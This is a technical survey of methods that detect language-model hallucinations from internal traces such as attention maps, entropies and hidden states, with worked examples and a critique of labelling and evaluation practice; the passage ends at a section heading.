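# Compact hallucination features from the internal traces of language models

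## What a generation trace contains and what a good feature must do

A language model is a computer program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its answers to questions usually read well whether or not they are true. Researchers call a fluent answer a hallucination when it is false, or when the text supplied to the model does not support it. Hallucination detectors try to flag such answers automatically. Some look the answer up in a database, and others put the same question to the model several times and measure how far the answers agree. Others use the generation trace, which is the record of the numbers the model computes while it writes. The trace is easy to collect but enormous.

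In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small classifiers on a model's internal states. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) cites that paper as part of the growing evidence that these states carry cues to hallucination. The open questions are how few numbers are enough to capture those cues, whether a person can interpret the numbers, and whether they still work on a task or model the detector was not trained on.

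### How a transformer writes a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the easiest way to understand the design is to follow one token through it, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) does. The model first replaces the token with a vector, a fixed list of numbers that carries general information about the token and does not depend on its neighbours. In the 8-billion-parameter model of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through that model's 32 layers. Each layer adds to it without erasing anything, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The value of that sum after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer.

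Two parts of each layer do the adding. The attention part carries information between tokens. It has 32 heads per layer in this model, and each head computes a "query" vector for the current token and a "key" vector for the current token and every earlier one. The head multiplies the query with each key, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). It then uses these weights to blend information from all those positions and adds the result to the current token. In this way the word "bank" can pick up "water" and "mud" from earlier in the sentence and come to represent a riverbank. The table of weights for one head is called its attention map.

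The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. It multiplies the state by a matrix, passes each result through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to 4,096 entries. The values in the middle are the layer's neurons, and this model has 14,336 of them per layer. Much of the recall of facts learned in training seems to happen here.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. (Researchers can apply the same matrix to earlier layers to see a provisional prediction, a technique called the logit lens.) The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

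pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again.

### How large the record is

Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens and answers in 100. The first answer token has attention weights over 1,001 positions, counting itself, and the hundredth has them over 1,100. Over the whole answer, each head produces 105,050 weights.

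| Part of the trace | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 32 layers × 100 tokens × 4,096 entries | 13.1 million |
| Attention weights | 32 layers × 32 heads × 105,050 positions | 107.6 million |
| Logits | 100 tokens × 128,000 vocabulary entries | 12.8 million |

The total is about 133 million numbers for one short paragraph. This excludes the neurons, which would add another 46 million, and everything the model computed while reading the prompt. Attention is the largest row and the only one that grows with the prompt. A 2,000-token prompt would nearly double the attention row.

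The feature sets that researchers have extracted are tiny compared with the full trace. A feature is one number computed from the trace and given to a classifier. One set has 7 features, another has 96, and Sharma and colleagues use 896. A method that keeps one number for each attention head of this model has 32 × 32 = 1,024. The trace is about 130,000 times larger than even the largest of these sets.

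Recording a trace requires access to the model's internals, so most experiments use models with downloadable weights. Commercial services expose much less. Fabrizio and Guy, in *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, note that in March 2026 ChatGPT offered log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Teacher forcing partly overcomes this limit. The researcher feeds a finished text to a model, which computes hidden states, attention and logits at every position just as it would when generating text, except that the next token is already fixed. This model can be different from the one that wrote the text, so a small open model can serve as a proxy and supply a trace for another model's answer.

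### Entropy

Many compact features are entropies. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads:

H = −Σ p ln p

With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat. Suppose that only four tokens could follow "The capital of Australia is". If the model gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 nats. If it gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.28 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39 for an even split. The formula works for any set of positive numbers that sum to one, so it also applies to the weights an attention head assigns to tokens. Their entropy is low when the head concentrates on a few tokens and high when it spreads its attention over many.

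Fabrizio and Guy argue that the whole distribution contains information that the chosen token's probability does not. For example, when the chosen token has probability 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 nats if one other token has the remaining 0.6, but 3.13 nats if sixty other tokens have 0.01 each. A detector that uses only the chosen token's probability cannot distinguish these cases.

Entropy measures spread, though, and not truth. A model that has absorbed a common mistake in training can put 0.97 on "Sydney".

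### What counts as a hallucination, and where the labels come from

A factual hallucination is a false claim about the world, while a contextual hallucination is a claim that the supplied text does not support. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article contains only a contextual hallucination, and one that faithfully repeats the article's mistake contains only a factual one.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) turns the distinction into two rules. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is hallucinated if any claim in it does not follow from the reference. Under the factual rule, it is hallucinated if any claim contradicts the reference, or if any specific, checkable claim is untrue. The rules give the same label to a bare correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added, but different labels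 to a correct answer with a true detail added. For example, if the reference for "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" is "William Shakespeare", then "Shakespeare, around 1600" is a hallucination under the first rule and correct under the second.

Every detector in this field is trained on labels, or at least scored against them, so label errors matter a good deal. Human annotation is the most trustworthy source of labels and the most expensive. Valjakka and colleagues put 300 questions to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and one annotator labelled all 900 answers by the factual rule. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is strong agreement, but it still leaves some label noise that no detector can be expected to predict.

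String matching takes little compute. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and reference share in the same order and converts its length into a score from 0 to 1. Published detectors have counted an answer as hallucinated if it scores below a cut-off, such as 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. This can mislabel both correct and wrong answers. If the reference is "Paris", the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and fails all three cut-offs. If the reference is that full sentence, the wrong answer "The capital of France is Berlin" scores 0.83 and passes all three.

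Whether ROUGE-L mostly raises false alarms or misses hallucinations depends on the cut-off. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 with the consensus of three annotators and found that only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L flagged were wrong. The sample of 200 deliberately included many cases where ROUGE-L and a model judge disagreed, so the figure is probably higher for ordinary answers. When Valjakka and colleagues tuned the cut-off to fit human labels, it fell to between 0.03 and 0.07, and most of ROUGE-L's errors were then missed hallucinations. On answers from Llama-3-8B, it missed 68 and raised 25 false alarms. Measures that compare meanings instead of words did little better. A model that tested whether the reference logically entails the answer did worse because it applied the faithfulness rule strictly, and at least 98% of its errors were false alarms.

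The third common source of labels is a judge, a large language model that compares the answer with the reference. The wording of the prompt can matter more than the strength of the judge. With a faithfulness-style prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers that Mistral-7B had written. With a prompt that separated "absent from the reference" from "contradicted by it", it flagged 40, and its kappa with the human labels rose from 0.02 to 0.62. The kappa for Claude Opus 4.7 rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. A model judge's label is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it.

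### Four steps from trace to score

With labels in hand, detection becomes a problem in data mining:

1. Record the trace of each answer, or some part of it.
2. Summarise it over tokens and layers, so that answers of different lengths yield the same number of values.
3. Select a few of those values, or project all of them onto a few combinations.
4. Classify the answer from what is left.

The second step, going from token values to a judgment of the whole answer, can introduce errors. Suppose an answer of 100 tokens contains one doubtful token, such as a date, with an entropy of 1.28 nats, while the other 99 each have 0.17. The doubtful token raises the mean entropy only from 0.17 to 0.18, which is easy to miss. Taking the maximum preserves the 1.28, but longer answers are more likely to have a high maximum even when nothing is wrong. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues,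 2025) lists five options: pool all tokens, use only the first, use only the last, test each token separately, or test sliding windows. Under the last two, a single alarm flags the whole answer. If a token-level test raises a false alarm on 1% of tokens, independently, a correct answer of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of being flagged.

In the third step, selection keeps existing quantities from identifiable parts of the model, such as one head in one layer. Projection builds new quantities, each a weighted sum of thousands of the original ones. For the same number of features, projection usually preserves more of the variation in the data, but the new features no longer correspond to individual parts of the model.

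The classifier in the fourth step is often a probe, a small model trained on features or hidden states without changing the language model. The standard choice, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a fitted weight, adds the products and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

### How to score a detector

A detector gives each answer a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated, recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, and F1 combines them:

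F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on the threshold and on how common hallucinations are. In the data of Valjakka and colleagues, 72% of answers to HotpotQA questions and 30% of answers to TriviaQA questions were hallucinated. A useless detector that flags every answer would have an F1 of 0.84 on HotpotQA and 0.47 on TriviaQA.

AUROC avoids both problems. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) stresses that this differs from knowing how often a model errs on average, because a correct error rate does not identify which answers are wrong. The paper cites a published average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and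 measures how widely their meanings vary. The paper estimates that filtering out hallucinations reduces usefulness by less than 5% only once AUROC reaches 0.95.

Faulty labels still distort AUROC. *The Illusion of Progress* tested perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, as a hallucination detector on Mistral-7B's answers to one question set. For the same answers and detector, the AUROC was 0.85 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.58 with labels from a model judge.

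How the data is split into training and test sets can also inflate the result. Many experiments sample ten answers per question. If the researcher shuffles all the answers together and trains on three quarters of them, a question lands in both sets with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰, or about 94%. The detector can then score well by recognising questions it saw in training. A question-level split prevents this by keeping all answers to a question in the same set. Sharma and colleagues tested HARP, a detector that works from final-layer hidden states, with both splits on the same answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, its AUROC was 81.0% with shuffled answers and 67.7% with the question-level split, a gap larger than many of the improvements that papers in this field report.

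Even a clean split leaves a subtler problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) describes two questions with ten responses each, where a score reaches an AUROC of 0.9 over all twenty and 0.5 within each question. The following counts produce those figures. On an easy question the model gives nine correct answers and one hallucination; on a hard one it gives one correct answer and nine hallucinations. The detector ignores the answers and assigns 0.1 to everything under the easy question and 0.9 to everything under the hard one. There are 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer:

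| Hallucinated answer from | Correct answer from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question | Easy question | 81 | 81 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 (ties) | 4.5 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 (ties) | 4.5 |
| Easy question | Hard question | 1 | 0 |

The total credit is 90 out of 100, so the pooled AUROC is 90%. Within-question AUROC counts only the 18 pairs that share a question. All 18 are ties, so the within-question AUROC is 50%.

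Such a detector can warn that a question is risky, but it cannot pick the good answer out of ten, and it does not measure anything in the trace that separates a true answer from a false one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HARP scored 77.5% pooled and 67.8% within questions with the same Qwen model. On a set of reading questions, HARP did slightly better within questions than pooled. Papers compute the within-question measure differently. Sharma and colleagues pool the correct-hallucinated pairs from all questions, so a question with five correct and five hallucinated answers contributes 25 pairs and a nine-to-one question only 9, whereas *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* computes an AUROC for each question and averages them equally.

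### Compact, interpretable, transferable

A good feature set should be small, understandable to a person, and effective outside the setting where it was developed. Each property needs a test because it is easy to claim.

The obvious test of compactness is to count the classifier's inputs. Compactness matters because labels are scarce, and a classifier with thousands of inputs and only a few hundred labelled questions can fit chance patterns in the sample. But the input count can understate a method's complexity. The 896 features of Sharma and colleagues depend on about 1.3 million fitted coefficients when the model is LLaMA-3.1-8B, although fitting those takes no labels. A second test is whether the features outperform an even smaller set. *The Illusion of Progress* found that the mean and standard deviation of answer length rivalled or outperformed semantic entropy, so a more complex feature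 set is justified only if it outperforms length.

Interpretability is harder to define. A reasonable minimum is that a person can say in advance what a high value of the feature means and whether it should accompany more or less hallucination, and that this relationship then holds on new data. Attention entropy has passed a modest version of this test. Wang and colleagues found it higher in hallucinated than in factual outputs on a factual dataset and on news summaries, with a smaller gap on the summaries. A stricter test is to intervene on the feature and see whether the output changes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes how researchers amplified an internal direction associated with the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, after which the model steered every conversation to the bridge. This shows that the direction helps to produce the text. A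 feature that only correlates with hallucination may be a by-product of something else, such as a difficult topic.

Transfer means using a detector on a task, dataset, language or model other than the one it was trained on. To test it, researchers freeze the detector, score the new data, and compare the AUROC with 50%, which is chance level, and with the AUROC of a detector trained on the new data. They should state anything they refit, because moving a threshold, fitting a map between two models on unlabelled answers, and retraining the classifier adapt the detector to very different degrees. A high score on the original data is weak evidence of transfer, since the detector may have learned from the questions alone. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) finds that hallucination rates vary by subject and question format, and a detector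 may have learned those patterns.

The three aims conflict. Projection is the most efficient way to compress hidden states, but as Sharma and colleagues point out, the directions it yields are unique only up to sign, order and rotation. The twelfth feature of one model therefore has no counterpart in another, even when both models have 896 features. Raw hidden states cannot be compared across models either. A probe with 4,096 weights cannot accept the 3,584-entry states of Qwen2.5-7B, and even when the sizes match, the entries mean different things in different models.

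A single neuron or head is a compact feature and easy to locate. Its meaning is less certain, because one neuron can take part in dozens or hundreds of unrelated features, and its location does not carry over to a model with a different layout. Quantities that every transformer has, such as the entropy of the next-token distribution, are the natural candidates for transfer between models and are also easy to explain. However, they discard the most information, and their values are not fully comparable across models. The maximum entropy is 11.8 nats with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 10.4 with one of 32,000, so a threshold fitted on one model may be wrong for another.

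## Attention maps reduced to ratios and eigenvalues

A model that invents a detail in a summary may be attending to its own earlier words when it should be attending to the article. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into one ratio per attention head. Later researchers used quantities from graph theory, which gave slightly better scores but are harder to interpret.

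### The lookback ratio

Suppose the supplied text has N tokens and the model has already written t − 1 tokens of its answer. For one head, let α be the attention weight on a given token. The method takes two averages and compares them:

A(context) = (1/N) × sum of α over the N supplied tokens

A(new) = (1/(t − 1)) × sum of α over the t − 1 new tokens

LR = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

A(context) and A(new) are averages per token, not totals, so a head can put most of its weight on the article and still have a low ratio. If the article has 1,000 tokens, the answer so far has 50, and the head puts 80% of its weight on the article, then A(context) is 0.0008, A(new) is 0.004 and the ratio is 0.17. A head that spreads its weight evenly over all tokens has a ratio of 0.5 at any length. At the first answer token, there are no earlier answer tokens to average over, so *LEMON* (2026), a later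 paper on monitoring models through their attention maps, sets A(new) to zero, which makes the ratio 1.

LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each token yields 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged them over a span of text and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the span was factual. The training data were the model's summaries of 1,000 CNN/Daily Mail articles and its answers, based on supplied documents, to 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. GPT-4o marked the passages that the source did not support. It labelled 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct, and its labels agreed with human judgment on 97% of a sample of 70 summaries.

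The authors tested the detector in two settings. In the easier one, the annotations set the boundaries of each span, so every span is either entirely hallucinated or entirely free of hallucination. In the other, a window of eight tokens slides along the answer and counts as hallucinated if it contains any hallucinated content. They compared the detector with a classifier trained on the hidden states of layer 28. The table gives AUROC in percent.

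| Features | Trained on | Spans, same task | Spans, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | Questions | 91.2 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 66.1 |
| Lookback ratios | Summaries | 88.8 | 82.0 | 85.3 | 66.0 |
| Hidden states | Questions | 91.4 | 83.6 | 97.3 | 57.7 |
| Hidden states | Summaries | 83.3 | 84.7 | 95.2 | 58.8 |

The evidence for the ratios is in the last two columns. The classifier trained on hidden states scored about ten points above the ratios on its training task but seven or eight points below them on the other task, so much of what it had learned was specific to its dataset. With fixed spans, neither kind of feature transferred consistently better. A live detector isn't given the start and end of suspicious spans, so 66% is the more realistic figure for transfer between tasks.

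Lookback Lens can also fail when hallucinations are rare. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, trained it to label individual tokens in RAGTruth, a collection of annotated responses from six models, using attention maps from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its best F1 was 20.5% on question answering and close to zero on summaries and data-to-text, because it labelled almost every token as clean. The ratios may still have ranked the tokens usefully, but the standard method needs adjusting when few tokens are hallucinated.

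The detector could not be transferred directly to LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, because its 1,600 heads have no obvious pairing with the 7B model's 1,024. Chuang and colleagues ran the 13B model over the 7B model's answers, fitted a linear regression that reconstructs the 7B ratios from the 13B ones, and passed the result to the 7B classifier. The regression has about 1.6 million coefficients but needs no hallucination labels. With fixed spans, and question answering for both training and testing, the AUROC was 80.6%, against 93.3% for a classifier trained on the 13B model itself. When the task changed as well, it was 73.5% on summaries and 78.2% on questions, against 84.0% and 84.3%. Chuang and colleagues call the cross-model results slightly worse, which understates a loss of 6 to 13 points, though the results are still well above chance.

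The same classifier can steer generation. At each step the model samples eight candidate chunks of eight tokens, and the program keeps the one the classifier scores best. A classifier trained only on CNN/Daily Mail summaries raised the share of correct summaries on XSum, another news dataset, from 49.0% to 58.6%. The candidates at each step all continue the same text, so the classifier cannot have succeeded just by recognising difficult articles. The result is therefore better evidence that the ratios separate good continuations from bad ones than a pooled AUROC is.

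More attention to the article goes with a factual answer for heads with positive coefficients, but with a hallucinated one for heads with negative coefficients. The definition of the ratio doesn't determine which sign a given head will have. When the authors trained on questions and tested on summaries, the 100 heads with the largest coefficients of either sign nearly matched the full set (82.8% against 85.3%). The 100 most positive heads reached only 75.4% and the 100 most negative 74.4%. The authors conjecture that the negative heads keep an answer consistent with itself and so ought to attend to the new tokens.

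### The map as a graph

The lookback ratio divides tokens into two groups and ignores everything else about the map. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, kept a value for each of many tokens. They treat the map as a weighted graph in which tokens are the nodes and the attention from token u to an earlier token i, written aᵤᵢ, is the weight of an edge. Graph theorists use a matrix called the Laplacian to find bottlenecks in networks, and the authors suspected that hallucinations accompany some blockage in the flow of information between tokens. Their method, LapEigvals, computes

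L = D − A

where A is the attention map and D is a matrix with zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The diagonal entries are

dᵢ = (sum of column i of A) / (number of non-zero entries in column i)

Column i holds the weight that token i receives from itself and from every later token, so dᵢ is the average attention it receives. Here is a map for three tokens:

| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
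|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From token 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| From token 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The columns sum to 2.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and they have three, two and one non-zero entries. The averages are therefore 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Subtracting A from D gives the Laplacian:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Row 3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0 |

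The eigenvalues of L are the numbers λ for which the determinant of L − λI is zero, where I is the identity matrix. Finding them is normally expensive. But no token can attend to a later one, so everything above the diagonal is zero, and the determinant of such a matrix is just the product of its diagonal entries:

(−0.3 − λ)(0.2 − λ)(0 − λ) = 0

The eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, −0.3, 0.2 and 0. Each equals the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so its eigenvalue is never positive, and the last token's eigenvalue is always zero. A large eigenvalue means that later tokens attend to a token more than it attends to itself.

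That is easy to understand, but it has little to do with bottlenecks. Two long maps with the same column averages and diagonals have identical eigenvalues, even if they route information along quite different paths.

LapEigvals keeps the k largest eigenvalues from each head, with k up to 100. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives up to 102,400 values per answer. Principal component analysis, which projects data onto the directions in which it varies most, then reduces these values to 512 inputs for a logistic regression. The projection has about 52 million coefficients, so the number 512 understates the method's complexity. After the projection, no input corresponds to a particular head. Keeping 100 eigenvalues also requires a text of at least 100 tokens.

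The tests covered three models and six question-answering datasets, and counted an answer as hallucinated if GPT-4o-mini judged it incorrect. On answers sampled at temperature 1.0, LapEigvals had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC ranged from 0.791 on SQuADv2 to 0.889 on TriviaQA. One of the baselines used the eigenvalues of the attention map itself, which also lie on the diagonal and are the tokens' attention to themselves (1, 0.2 and 0.1 in the example). That feature scored 0.843 on TriviaQA, so the attention a token receives from later tokens adds information.

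Before training any classifier, the authors tested each head of Llama-3.1-8B separately on TriviaQA answers, using a Mann-Whitney U test, which detects whether values in one group tend to rank above those in another. Hallucinated and correct answers differed at p < 0.05 in 91% of heads on the ten largest Laplacian eigenvalues, and in 80% on the comparison feature. The paper's caption calls that feature AttentionScore in one place and attention eigenvalues in another, but both come from the map's diagonal. These percentages are easy to overrate, because with thousands of answers a slight difference is enough for significance, and a two-sided test counts heads that differ in either direction.

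To test transfer between datasets, the authors trained on one dataset and tested on another, again with Llama-3.1-8B. LapEigvals lost about as large a share of its AUROC as the other attention features, and in several cases less. Because it started higher, it also had the highest score after transfer, except on TruthfulQA, where every method transferred poorly. The authors suggest that TruthfulQA's small size or class imbalance may be responsible. They did not test transfer between models, because a probe fitted to one arrangement of layers and heads cannot take input from another.

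### Attention sinks

The following year the same research group found a simpler description of what LapEigvals measures. Language models put much of their attention on a few tokens that carry little meaning, such as the marker that begins every sequence. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, define a token's sink score as the average attention it receives, which is the dᵢ of the Laplacian. A Laplacian eigenvalue is thus a sink score minus self-attention. (The formula in the 2026 paper divides by a count that is one too small and reaches zero at the last token. The identity is exact with the 2025 normalisation.)

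The SinkProbe detector sorts the sink scores in each head and feeds the largest few to a logistic regression, without the projection step. It was compared with earlier attention detectors on four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets, with the same answers and the same five-fold cross-validation for every detector. GPT-4.1 labelled most of the answers, and a program checked the arithmetic in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 model-dataset combinations, but most of its leads were around 0.01, no larger than the typical variation between folds.

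Among the older methods, Lookback Lens surprisingly scored higher than LapEigvals in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in 10 and the same in one. SinkProbe scored only about 0.01 higher than Lookback Lens on average. For question answering and mathematics, then, the graph-based features are little more accurate than Lookback Lens, which uses a plain ratio and dates from 2024.

The same results also weaken the usual explanation of the ratio. The questions in TriviaQA and NQ-Open come without a passage, so the only "context" is the question and its instructions. Lookback Lens still scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on TriviaQA, so its ratios must measure something other than faithfulness to a document there.

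Sinks may be part of the explanation. The highest-ranked sink is almost always in the prompt and is typically the opening marker, while lower-ranked sinks are increasingly found in the answer. The most frequent sinks are special tokens, spaces, punctuation and formatting marks. A high share of attention on the prompt can therefore mean that a head is attending to a marker with no content. Binkowski and colleagues (2026) point out that attention to these prompt sinks does not show that the model is using the supplied text.

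SinkProbe is also more compact than LapEigvals. When retrained with a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients to exactly zero, it kept 38 of 6,720 sink scores on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B and 510 of 12,800 on NQ-Open with the larger Mistral-Nemo, at comparable accuracy. Each surviving coefficient belongs to one head and one rank, so a person can at least locate it. The SinkProbe paper describes the link between sinks and hallucination as a correlation, and proposes disabling heads to see whether the hallucinations change.

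### Outgoingness percentiles

Fixed percentiles avoid the need for a minimum number of tokens. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, start from Forman-Ricci curvature, a geometric measure of how far the flow through a graph depends on a single edge. The full calculation is slow on long texts, so they drop its most expensive term and keep a quantity they call mutual outgoingness:

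outgoingness(u, v) = d(u) + d(v)

Here d(u) is the total weight on the edges from token u to its neighbours. All the weights a token assigns sum to one, so d(u) can vary only if it excludes the token's attention to itself. On that reading, the three-token map above has d values of 0, 0.8 and 0.9, and its pairs have outgoingness of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.7. This fits the authors' description of low outgoingness as self-focused attention and high outgoingness as broad sharing of context. For each head, they take the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of outgoingness over the pairs, along with the entropy of the map. This gives four numbers per head at any text length, or 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, which then go through the same projection and logistic regression as in LapEigvals.

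The authors tested four models on TruthfulQA and NQ-Open at two sampling temperatures. They compared the four-number set with two baselines, LapEigvals and EigenScore, which samples several answers and measures how far their hidden states diverge. They report an average gain of about 3.4 AUC points over the baselines. Against LapEigvals alone, the average gain was 2.9 points, with results ranging from a loss of 1.6 to a gain of 9.5.

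Different labels could change the scores by more than that. In its original paper, LapEigvals had an AUROC of 82.7% for Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Open at temperature 1.0. Jalilifard and colleagues followed the same set-up but used GPT-4 as the judge, and obtained 76.2%. The comparison within their study is still fair, since every detector was scored against the same labels, but scores from the two papers cannot be compared directly.

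The patterns behind the scores vary by model. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, hallucinated answers had higher outgoingness and higher attention entropy. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, the layer averages barely differed, but tokens attended more to themselves in hallucinated answers. In most Llama and Mistral heads, they attended less to themselves. The detector still reached 82% to 84% on Phi-4, so the probe can get enough signal from particular heads even when the layer averages barely differ.

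Jalilifard and colleagues interpret the Llama and Mistral result as impaired context sharing, but by their definition, high outgoingness means broad sharing. The classifier works equally well under either description, so there is reason to be careful with both.

### Does spread-out attention signal hallucination?

Wang and colleagues found higher attention entropy in hallucinated text, but other studies have produced mixed evidence for this pattern.

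The highest score for this feature comes from *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026). The study fed models correct and hallucinated answers from existing benchmarks, rather than having them write their own, and measured the attention entropy of the last answer token, averaged over the heads of a layer. On HaluEval-QA, where a passage of evidence precedes each question, first-layer entropy was higher for hallucinated answers, with an AUROC of 0.941 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.902 for Mistral-7B and 0.866 for Qwen2.5-7B. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer.

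The effect did not appear on three datasets without a passage. Aiersilan measured the first, middle and last layers for nine combinations of model and dataset. The best layer in each combination scored between 0.489 and 0.774, and it was never the first layer.

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, start from the opposite assumption. One of their detector's 18 signals is attention entropy, because they expect faithful reading to spread attention over many source tokens, while hallucination often collapses it onto a few memorised ones. But for another signal, which divides attention to the source by entropy, they describe low entropy as decisive grounding. Ogasa and Arase also assume that attention is balanced in faithful text and biased in hallucinated text.

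Results from mathematics don't clearly support either side. More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, computed the average attention entropy of each layer at every step of a solution and its standard deviation across layers, as well as the mean and maximum entropy over the whole solution. On GSM8K and the harder MATH-500, with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, these features predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70, compared with 0.58 to 0.69 for features from the output probabilities. In the classifier fitted for the 3B model, higher maximum entropy raised the predicted chance of a wrong answer, while higher mean entropy lowered it.

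| Study | Where the entropy comes from | Task | Entropy when hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiersilan | Last answer token, first layer | Questions with a passage, answers supplied | Higher |
| Jalilifard and colleagues | Whole map, all layers | Questions without a passage | Higher in Llama and Mistral, little change in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B |
| Singh and colleagues | Each head and layer of a separate reading model | Several tasks with source text | Lower (assumed) |
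| Ogasa and Arase | Every answer token, divided by the maximum for its position | Summaries, questions and data-to-text with source text | Lower (assumed) |
| More and Pawar | Every step, averaged over heads and layers | Mathematics | Maximum and mean have opposite signs |

These studies used the same name for different measurements, and they disagree partly because they chose different layers. In the first layer, the last answer token's state is still just its own embedding, because attention has not yet brought in information from other tokens. A first-layer head can respond to which words appear and where, for instance when the answer ends on a word that also occurs in the passage, but it cannot compare the answer's meaning with the evidence. Much of the 0.941 may therefore come from word overlap, or from a difference in how the supplied correct and hallucinated answers end. Deeper layers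 can reflect more, but the useful depth depends on the task. For attention to the source in LLaMA-3-8B, Singh and colleagues found that the best layer was at 12% of the model's depth for data-to-text and at 81% for question answering.

The maximum entropy of attention over n tokens is ln n, which is 4.6 nats at position 100 and 6.9 at position 1,000. If hallucinated answers are longer, their last tokens can have higher entropy just because of their position. Ogasa and Arase divide the entropy by its maximum to remove this effect, while Aiersilan uses the raw value.

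Attention sinks distort entropy further. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the opening marker and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 other tokens. Its entropy is 1.0 nats. If the marker's share falls to 0.5, the entropy rises to 4.1 nats, although the head still weights the other tokens equally. Such an increase doesn't indicate how carefully the model read the text.

Whether hallucination goes with higher or lower attention entropy may depend on the task. The answer to a factual question can sit in one phrase, so a faithful model should concentrate its attention there, whereas a faithful summary has to draw on many sentences. Both directions could even occur within one task. If faithful reading spreads attention evenly over ten relevant tokens, its entropy is 2.3 nats. Attention fixed on one irrelevant token has zero entropy, and attention spread evenly over the whole 1,000-token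 passage has 6.9 nats. Hallucinations would then fall on both sides of the faithful value, but logistic regression gives the feature a single coefficient, whose sign would depend on which failure was more common in the training data.

All this limits how researchers can interpret a fitted coefficient. A coefficient describes the effect of one feature while the others stay fixed, so the coefficients of correlated features can have opposite signs. The mean and maximum in the mathematics study probably rise together, so the sign on the mean does not show that failed solutions have lower average entropy. The classifier may be responding to how far the maximum exceeds the mean. Before interpreting a coefficient, a researcher should check the feature on its own, at a stated layer and token position, and repeat the check on a second dataset.

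Singh and colleagues compared their signals on new data. They cut source documents to 1,200 characters for training, then tested on LLM-AggreFact, whose documents average about 3,000 characters. With Pythia-1.4B as the reading model, attention entropy was one of the two signals whose direction flipped the most.

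## Token probabilities read as a time series

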